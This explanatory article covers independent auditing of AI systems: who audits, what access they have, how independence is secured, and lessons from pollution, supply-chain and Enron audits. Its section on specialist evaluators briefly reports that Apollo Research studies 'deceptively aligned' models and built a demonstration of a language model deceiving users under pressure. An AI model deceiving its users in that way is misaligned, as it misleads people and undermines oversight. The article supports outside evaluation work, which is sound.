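# Independent auditing of AI systems: who audits, what they can see, and why their checks do not fit together

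## What an AI audit is

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, face-recognition products, algorithms used by courts and child-welfare offices, and more recently the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Much of the vocabulary comes from older trades, especially accounting, in which outside firms check a company's books and investors rely on the result. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which is not specific to AI, defines an audit as an independent process of obtaining objective evidence and determining how far an organisation fulfils the criteria.

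People who work on AI use the word more loosely. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, criticises the use of "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes as names for very different activities. The differences matter because each activity supports a different kind of conclusion.

### Three parties and four parts

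The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard that accountants use for assurance work outside ordinary financial statements, describes three parties. A "practitioner" examines something for which a "responsible party" answers, so that "intended users" can have more confidence in it. In an AI audit, the practitioner is the auditor, the responsible party is the auditee (usually the developer), and the intended users are the people who rely on the report, who might be customers, regulators, insurers or members of the public.

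The people who rely on the report are the part of an audit most easily left out. Under *The five elements*, guidance from ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, an engagement qualifies as assurance only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party. An engagement within a single company can meet this condition if the managers run the operation and the board relies on the report about it, but not if the managers commission the report and are its only users.

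An audit has four parts: a claim or duty, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a vendor claims that its software for scoring job applicants treats men and women alike. (If the vendor had made no claim, the audit could instead test its legal duty not to discriminate.) The auditor needs a criterion for "alike". One option is the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The auditor divides the lower group's pass rate by the higher group's and treats a result below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the tool screens out one group disproportionately. The evidence might be records of who applied and who passed, the source code, or interviews with the engineers. The conclusion states whether the claim holds under the criterion.

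An audit's usefulness depends heavily on its criterion. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The four-fifths rule is easy to understand but far from complete. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass, because the rule compares groups' selection rates and doesn't test whether the tool picks qualified applicants.

### What separates an audit from its neighbours

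*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a long proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, offers the clearest set of definitions. "Assessment" is its widest term and covers any effort, however informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or company. Evaluation measures or analyses those properties. Verification determines whether one specific claim or commitment is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

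In the hiring case, calculating the pass rates of men and women is an evaluation, which produces two numbers but doesn't judge whether they are acceptable. Checking that the vendor retrained its model in March, as it told its customers, is verification. An auditor may well do both, and then has to decide whether the criterion is met.

The IAASB similarly distinguishes "attestation" engagements, in which the company does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result, from "direct" engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring. An auditor who only checks the vendor's calculations can easily accept the vendor's choice of what to measure without examining it.

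Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. A red team might submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, or add a gap for parental leave, and keep varying the details until the score changes. One success shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, and an unsuccessful search proves little. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats red-teaming and benchmarking (running a model through a fixed set of test questions) as procedures subordinate to an audit, which seems right.

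In certification, a body issues a certificate or mark after an audit or a product test. An AI vendor may replace the model a month later while customers still see the old certificate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to expire, or at least trigger a review, when the facts they are based on change. Few writers on AI follow the distinction that ISO's certification standards make between audits and evaluations. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) explains that these standards use "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, so strictly speaking one audits the vendor's quality management and evaluates its software.

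Government inspection differs from auditing mainly in its authority. An inspector acts under a statute, can often proceed without the company's agreement, and may follow a bad finding with an order or a fine. The work can look just like an audit, and ISO lists statutory and regulatory audits as one type of third-party audit.

Some writers avoid the word "audit". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover auditing, evaluation and verification together.

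### First, second and third parties

A first-party review is the developer's review of itself. It includes internal audit, in which a team separate from the builders checks their work and reports to senior management or the board. A second-party review comes from someone with a contractual stake, such as the supplier's customer or an adviser hired by either of them. A third-party review comes from an outsider with no stake in the result.

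Papers disagree about how to classify an outside firm that the vendor pays to do an audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes such contractors, including the big four accounting firms, as second-party auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the firm an "external" auditor and keeps "third-party" for people whom the auditee did not hire. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls it an "internal" auditor because it has a contract with its target. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people would call the engagement a third-party audit but would not consider it external oversight, because the vendor pays for it.

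So one firm doing one job can carry any of four labels, and a reader learns very little from a press release that mentions an "independent third-party audit". Raji and colleagues conclude that one should look past the label to the particular arrangements. The IAASB's standard does exclude consulting from assurance, though a single firm may sell both. A consultant advises a client, whereas an auditor gives a conclusion that other people will rely on.

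### One hiring tool, four reviews

The vendor's data scientists will probably test the tool first. They have all the data they could want, and they choose how to group it for analysis. In a hypothetical case, 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Job B | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.67 |
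| Both jobs pooled | 60 of 200 | 58 of 200 | 0.97 |

If the team pools the two jobs, it can correctly calculate that the tool passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, and tell management so. But each job fails the rule on its own, one against women and the other against men, and pooling cancels out the failures.

Something close to this happened with race at pymetrics, a startup that screens applicants for employers. According to Fortune (2026), the company had pooled applicants across all employers and positions and found no disparity large enough to raise legal concern. A Stanford-led team then analysed each of 1,746 positions separately, which is how the rule is meant to work in US employment law, and found adverse impact in 10.62% of them. The researchers did not dispute the company's calculations. They thought it had asked the wrong question. (In any such analysis some small positions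 will fall below 0.8 by chance, so the treatment of small numbers is another choice that a reader needs to know about.)

A large employer thinking of buying the tool might, by contrast, hire a consultant to review it. The consultant reads the vendor's documentation, questions its staff, perhaps asks for a trial on the employer's own vacancies, and writes a private memo recommending that the employer buy, refuse, or buy on conditions. The consultant judges the tool against the employer's needs and legal exposure, and applicants never see the memo. When the vendor is the client, it may also control what the public hears. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring software vendor that engaged the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue mediated publication, and the reporting on the audit was conflicted.

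In the summer of 2020, a team at Northeastern University carried out an external audit of pymetrics. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports the company's claim that it tested each candidate model against the four-fifths rule before deployment and retrained it until it passed. According to the project page *Algorithm Audits*, the auditors mainly asked whether the source code faithfully carried out the process in the company's documentation. This is a good audit question because it is definite and an outsider with the code can answer it. But a favourable answer shows only that the vendor does what it says before deployment. It does not show how real applicants fare at a particular employer, which the Stanford-led team examined six years later.

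The audit also shows how blurred independence can become. Frida Polli, the company's co-founder, acknowledged in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* that pymetrics had hired the team. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the academic paper on the work, had eight authors, four of whom were pymetrics staff. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and the auditors could hardly have read the source code without the company's cooperation, but a sceptical reader would want to know about them.

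A regulator audits against its own criteria. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, audited consenting providers of AI recruitment tools. Its auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff (ICO, *AI tools in recruitment*, 2024). They found that some providers had guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from the application, or even from the name alone. The ICO judged these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and the providers had often processed them without a lawful basis. This could be a worse problem for the imaginary vendor than a poor ratio. If it inferred applicants' gender from their first names, every figure in the table above is suspect, and the guessing may itself be unlawful.

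The ICO made 296 recommendations. Companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. However, these companies had agreed to be audited, and vendors that would have refused an audit might have accepted fewer.

### Two hard cases

A journalist might create a few hundred fictitious applicants, run them through the vendor's public website without permission, and publish the pass rates. Raji and colleagues value such work highly but write that it is "not conventionally considered" auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, however, counts journalists as third-party auditors. The definition that Birhane and colleagues use would also include them, since it covers any independent assessment of an identified target, against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim.

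The broader view is more convincing here. The journalist has a claim to test, a criterion, evidence and a published conclusion, none of which requires the auditee's consent. A reporter who merely collected three complaints would not qualify, because the method would not be systematic. The journalist cannot see inside the tool, so the conclusion can cover only what the tool did with those applicants on those days. The work therefore falls outside the narrower idea of "frontier AI auditing" in Brundage and colleagues, which requires deep access to non-public information. Auditors without a contract are also vulnerable to corporate retaliation and to attacks on their methods, as Birhane and colleagues note.

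The opposite case is a safety organisation that tests a new general-purpose model before release under a confidentiality agreement, and may see much that the journalist cannot. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists two such organisations, METR and Apollo Research, among the existing "private auditors".

Pre-release testing often falls short of an audit. If the organisation measures how well a model can carry out a cyberattack and hands over the score, with no threshold to compare it against, it has done an evaluation. If only the developer receives the result, then by ICAEW's test nobody else is relying on it, and the work is closer to consulting. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements, so an audit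 can keep its evidence secret, but its conclusion has to reach someone outside, in words that the auditee did not choose. Pre-release testing becomes an audit when the tester works to stated criteria and can report whether the developer met them. Some testing already comes close to this. Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit supports, and equate the lowest with the peak of current practice.

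### Why anyone wants outside checks

The oldest reason for independent auditing is conflict of interest. A company that wants to sell its hiring tool, or release its model before a rival does, is a poor judge of whether the product is ready. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observes that entities evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. It adds that forcing companies to publish their internal evaluations may make those evaluations less candid. If so, that is a reason to prefer a separate outside check to publishing the internal one.

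Companies also have blind spots, even with the best intentions. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink in close-knit teams, and to testing by the British and American government AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But outsiders can miss things too. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested face-recognition products for years without measuring demographic differences. According to Raji and colleagues, it began to do so only after the Gender Shades audit, a project of the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League. The differences were large, with Asian and African American people up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

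A developer has good reasons not to publish its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its security arrangements or its research on weapons risks. Outsiders therefore cannot assess this material themselves, and many could not interpret it even if they had access. An auditor can examine it on their behalf and report a conclusion without releasing it.

The main doubt about audits is that a weak one may be worse than none, because it falsely reassures people. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use audits to create an impression of accountability. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under an American Civil Liberties Union test method, but the legal actions against it were about how it had obtained its photographs of faces. CDT warns that a badly designed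 system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and says New York City's hiring-tool law seems too narrow in scope to have changed much.

Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor was asked to do. This gap can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, an employer who reads that a hiring tool has passed an independent audit may assume that somebody checked it for the jobs the employer is about to advertise, when the auditor may only have checked that the code runs the vendor's own test.

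## Who examines AI systems, and to whom each answers

Many of the people who examine AI systems work for the companies that build them. The rest range from employees of accounting firms to members of campaign groups, and very few of them can make a company do anything.

### Safety teams and the three lines

The engineers who train a model usually run the first tests on it. Some developers then have a separate team test it before release, using prompts the engineers have never seen. These teams know the system better than any outsider can, but their managers want to ship it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that people with strong incentives to deploy quickly may play down a worrying result, consciously or not.

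Banks and other large companies try to manage this problem with the "three lines" model. The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks. The second is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance lawyers, who help and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill these roles at an AI company. A research lead who decides how to test a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would be in the first line. A lawyer who warns her that the tests fall short of a new regulation would be in the second. The internal auditor, in the third, would check whether the tests measure what the company thinks they measure and whether anybody acted on the lawyer's warning.

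The board needs its own source of information because outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. Schuett cites OpenAI's board as a cautionary example. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and board members reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. Schuett concedes that it is hard to say what an internal audit function would have changed.

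The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey covering 166 countries, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit on its own is a little better, though one of the studies he cites surveyed only 37 chief audit executives and measured how much managers thought risk had fallen. Critics also say that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and that no one is really in charge when several people share responsibility.

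AI companies have been slow to adopt even internal audit. The big technology firms have internal audit teams, but in 2022 these seemed to pay little attention to AI's risks to society. Schuett's later article found no public sign that frontier developers had set up an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) still found little evidence that anyone was checking these companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may change this. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose who provides the assurance.

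A company could hire its own internal auditors, bring in an outside firm, or put outside specialists under an in-house head of audit. Outsiders look more independent, but using them means sharing sensitive information outside the company. Gomez and colleagues also compare what internal auditors might examine. Audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance, which check things such as who can stop a release and whether warnings reach them, are cheaper and stay valid for longer. These rankings are their judgement, because there are hardly any such audits to measure.

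### An internal audit, step by step

AI researchers often use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit by a company's own employees, whether or not they report to the board. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses it this way. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper describes a procedure for auditing a product before launch, called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. It illustrates the procedure with an imaginary consultancy that has adopted ethical principles and has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

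In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product proposal, confirm which principles the product must meet and consider whom it could harm. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, but do little work on the system. The photo booth looks harmless at this point because the worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer, whereas a bad screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

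Mapping means finding out who built what. The auditors interview the engineers, review the history of the design, and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering for listing and ranking the foreseeable ways a product could fail. One possible failure is that the booth excludes autistic people, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

During artifact collection, the auditors check for a model card, which describes how the model was built and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which similarly documents the training data. If either is missing, they may be able to make the product team write it, or they can write it themselves. The booth's datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces in its training data are of people aged 45 or under.

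In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the risks they ranked highest, and chart each risk by likelihood and severity. They find that the smile detector works less well for some underrepresented groups, which puts the company's fairness principle in doubt.

Finally, in the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. For the smile detector, the plan might be to retrain it on more varied faces and leave it off by default. For the screening tool, it might be to cancel the project. The auditors keep the documents in a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what. A summary report accompanies the file.

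The procedure's main advantage is that internal auditors can examine the training data and early versions of the model while there is still time to abandon the project. Outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when a product may already have hurt people, and they can often see only its outputs. But the procedure doesn't specify how close to equal the detector's performance must be across groups. Both cases are invented, so they illustrate the method without showing that it prevents harm. Internal auditors also share an employer with the people they audit, and they report their findings mainly within the organization. Raji and colleagues warn that such audits could become "simply acts of reputation management".

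### Consultants and accounting firms

Consultants know a good deal about how organisations work and what their clients need, but the client decides what they look at and usually who reads the report.

Accounting firms do similar advisory work and also sell assurance. They have long experience of gathering evidence, testing a company's controls and handling confidential records, and their profession has rules for this work. The American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' body, told the government that AI auditors should likewise have licences, ethical standards and outside inspection of their work, according to NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024). PwC, one of the big four accounting firms, argued that whoever writes an assurance report should specify the scope of the work and the type of assurance it gives.

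Such experience carries over only partly to AI. Conventional security audits are well established, and some leading developers already buy them. An auditor can check who has permission to access a company's servers in much the same way whether the servers hold payroll records or a model's weights. Brundage and colleagues find that outside assessment of AI-specific risks, including how well a model withstands manipulation, is far less developed. An accounting firm that takes on this work has to hire or borrow the expertise.

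The large firms may also already do business with the companies that need auditing. A firm that designs a developer's controls one year and audits them the next is reviewing its own work. When the EU began to require yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, the Mozilla Foundation warned that few organisations were ready to do them and that many of the likely candidates had industry ties.

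### Specialist evaluators

A few small organisations specialise in testing the most capable models. METR, a nonprofit, tests what models can do by themselves on long tasks. SecureBio concentrates on biological risks, and Irregular on cyberattacks. Apollo Research (2024) described its focus as "deceptively aligned" systems, which appear to share their developers' goals but pursue others. For a British government summit on AI safety in 2023, it built a demonstration in which a language model deceived its users under pressure.

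Philanthropists and developers pay for most of this work. The evaluators usually report to the developer and publish as much as their contract allows. They know how to design a test for a dangerous ability, and because they work with several developers, they can compare one with another. However, they can't demand access. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may soften their conclusions to stay on good terms with a developer whose next model they want to test.

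It is debatable whether these organisations are auditors. According to Schuett, METR saw itself as a research organisation, though he counted it as an auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned it to evaluate their models. Brundage and colleagues regard METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels. (Three METR employees are among that paper's many authors.)

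Until recently, evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing then is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. Evaluators who test only the finished model also learn little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but the argument is still sound.

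In September 2026, leaders of several frontier companies called for embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, so consultants are starting to do the specialists' work. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

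An evaluator who works inside an AI developer can see more, but may find it harder to criticise the people they work beside. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and that no payment depend on their findings.

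Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about catastrophes caused by AI.

### Government testers and regulators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test frontier models, using public funds. AISI is part of the British technology ministry, and CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST. Brundage and colleagues say that AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that CAISI has substantially fewer resources.

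Both institutes have had deeper access than most evaluators when testing unreleased models. In some pilots, this access included internal documents and the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They can also draw on government expertise in national security, which helps them judge whether a model's advice on weapons is dangerous or only sounds alarming. Their reports go to the developer and the government. The public sees less, although AISI publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers.

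AISI and CAISI have tested models because developers agreed to it, whereas a regulator can act without a company's consent. If a developer refuses access, or releases a model despite a bad result, a tester without legal powers can only tell the company and the government what it thinks.

Governments have reasons to keep testing separate from enforcement. A developer will probably show more of an unreleased model to a body that cannot fine it. The science of testing is also young, and a legislature that wrote today's tests into law might have to rewrite them within months. The drawback is that the developer can stop cooperating whenever it wants. The separation is usual but not necessary, since a government can give its testers legal powers.

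The Information Commissioner's Office relied on consent for its audits of British recruitment tools, but it can also order an unwilling organisation to submit to an audit by serving an "assessment notice" under the Data Protection Act 2018. It can fine companies that break data protection law. Its authority is limited to that law, so it can examine whether a developer had the right to use people's personal data, but not whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

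Regulators also struggle to match private salaries and to keep up with new kinds of model. Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors should do most of the auditing of frontier AI, with governments setting minimum standards and punishing negligent auditors. They add that this would avoid giving any single institution too much power over AI. Many of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits or benefit from the demand. Several US proposals would similarly have government license private verification bodies.

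### Academics, journalists and campaigners

Anyone can test a product that is open to the public. Universities and grants fund the academics who do this, readers and advertisers fund journalists, and donors fund campaign groups. All three groups report to the public, and no contract lets the developer edit their findings. They are well placed to ask questions the developer would rather avoid, and some know the people affected by a system far better than its engineers do.

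Their work goes beyond tests of bias. One project, stampr-AI, checks whether a company has changed the model behind an online service by looking for changes in the model's "fingerprint". Others, including the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings, grade developers on their safety policies, relying mostly on public information.

Uninvited examiners have no inside access, and they may not be free to test the public product either. Security research requires trying to defeat a product's protections, which a company's terms of use can forbid. Brundage and colleagues want legal "safe harbours" for researchers who act in good faith.

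### How much of the field they cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of what developers and outsiders report. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. The paper scores each source from 0 to 3 on how fully it reported on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A 0 means the source reported nothing on the subject, and a 3 means it gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation and put it in context.

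Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The researchers searched for third-party papers subject by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias would be expected to describe its bias tests in detail. A developer's report could score 0 on every subject it left out. The scores also don't measure how good the tests were.

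Outside evaluators reported thoroughly on bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups, which they can test by using the model. They could assess little about labour conditions or energy use without the developer's records. Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties hardly covered it either. The public therefore learns little about some subjects from either side, and more outside evaluators wouldn't help there unless developers disclosed more.

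Some developers now disclose less than they used to. Reporting on environmental costs fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One, discussing environmental costs, said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

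The study left out the joint testing that developers do with AISI, METR and Apollo, because that work mostly concerns other subjects, such as biological weapons. Few people do this testing. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo had 15 to 20. Evaluators usually had at most a few weeks with a model, and sometimes only days.

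Coverage was also uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind used them too, but often without naming them. Meta, Mistral and xAI used them less consistently, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release. Most of the work concerned what models can do, particularly with weapons and cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. The embedded evaluations that began in autumn 2026 could start to fill that gap, but at only a few companies.

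Hiring more examiners will be slow. NTIA observed in 2024 that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI, and cited a comment from Anthropic that talent was concentrated inside private labs. Strict licensing might improve quality but leave even fewer people qualified to do the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. By that standard, an organisation of 20 people could not audit a whole frontier developer, though it could examine a particular claim well.

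The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of examiner. Individual contracts and laws vary.

| Examiner | Who pays | Who receives the report | Legal power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | The developer | Management | None |
| Internal audit function | The developer | The board, usually through its audit committee | None, though the board can replace executives |
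| Consultant | The client, either the developer or its customer | The client | None |
| Accounting firm giving assurance | Usually the company under audit | The company and others who rely on the conclusion | None |
| Specialist evaluator | Philanthropists and developers | The developer, and the public where the contract allows | None |
| Government tester | Taxpayers | The developer and the government, sometimes the public | Usually none |
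| Regulator | Taxpayers, or fees from industry | The regulator itself and the company, often the public | Can demand information, order changes and impose penalties, within its statute |
| Academic, journalist or campaign group | Universities, grants, readers or donors | The public | None |

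## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Consultants, accounting firms and some specialist evaluators are paid by the companies they examine, but they often call themselves independent. In some respects they are, because independence consists of several conditions, and an auditor can meet some but not others.

### What independence consists of

The simplest condition is that the auditor has no financial stake in the company. An auditor that owns shares in a developer, or gets half its income from it, may lose money by reporting bad news about it. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields typically limit the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. Auditors of frontier AI may struggle to stay below that limit because they have few potential clients.

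Auditors should also not review their own earlier advice, as an accounting firm does when it audits controls that it designed.

If the developer picks the auditor, a strict auditor may lose the next contract to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues point out that a promise to pay the same fee whatever the findings doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still expect the findings to affect its future work or access.

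The auditor also needs control over the scope and methods of its work. A developer that cannot change the results may still decide which product the auditor examines or rule out certain questions. And the auditor must be free to report the findings in its own words to the people who rely on them.

A large accounting firm with thousands of clients depends little on any one of them for income, but each client still chooses the firm and agrees the scope of the audit. A university team may take a company's money and keep full control of what it publishes. A journalist who investigates a company uninvited usually meets all these conditions for independence but cannot see the source code. Some of the laws and bills of 2026 turn a few of the conditions into legal duties.

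### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit,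 while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. At the reformed plants, they assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced "back-checks", typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

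Near the end, the same colleges back-checked a sample of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, ordinary auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick one just under the limit, which passes without looking too good. The table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

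| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed plants | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the reformed system, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

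About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at those under the reformed audits. This result is less solid than the one on false reports, because the difference came mainly from water pollution, with little change in air pollution, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings at plants under ordinary audits are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Duflo and colleagues think these plants were responding to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

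The researchers tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their readings, and back-checks would achieve little if plants could still reward auditors for a reputation for leniency.

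### Factory inspections for global brands

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines a different market, in which multinational brands commission audits of working conditions at their suppliers. These audits have had mixed success. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Some were trapped behind locked emergency exits.

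The study used nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing company, covering almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may look mainly where the problems were last time, or may have come to sympathise with the managers.

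The analysis compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the gaps. But nobody assigned the payer at random, and there were no back-checks to show how many violations auditors had missed. The effect of payment is also much smaller than the effect of the whole package in Gujarat, possibly because the supplier often paid the auditor without choosing it. Short and colleagues suggest that factories may have picked their own auditor only for a small group of certification audits.

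### Enron and Arthur Andersen

A big auditor with a famous name should have more to lose from a false report than a small firm in Surat. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, an American energy company. It also earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from the audit. Enron hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and Andersen approved the accounts. Enron collapsed in late 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about the audit, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that year. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.)

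Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, put a committee of the board in charge of hiring the auditor instead of the managers, and created a body to supervise auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change their audit firm periodically, but Congress did not require it. The law did much more to keep auditors from reviewing their own advice than to change who chooses and pays them, which is still the company they audit.

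Credit ratings have a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the company-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake.

### What carries over to AI

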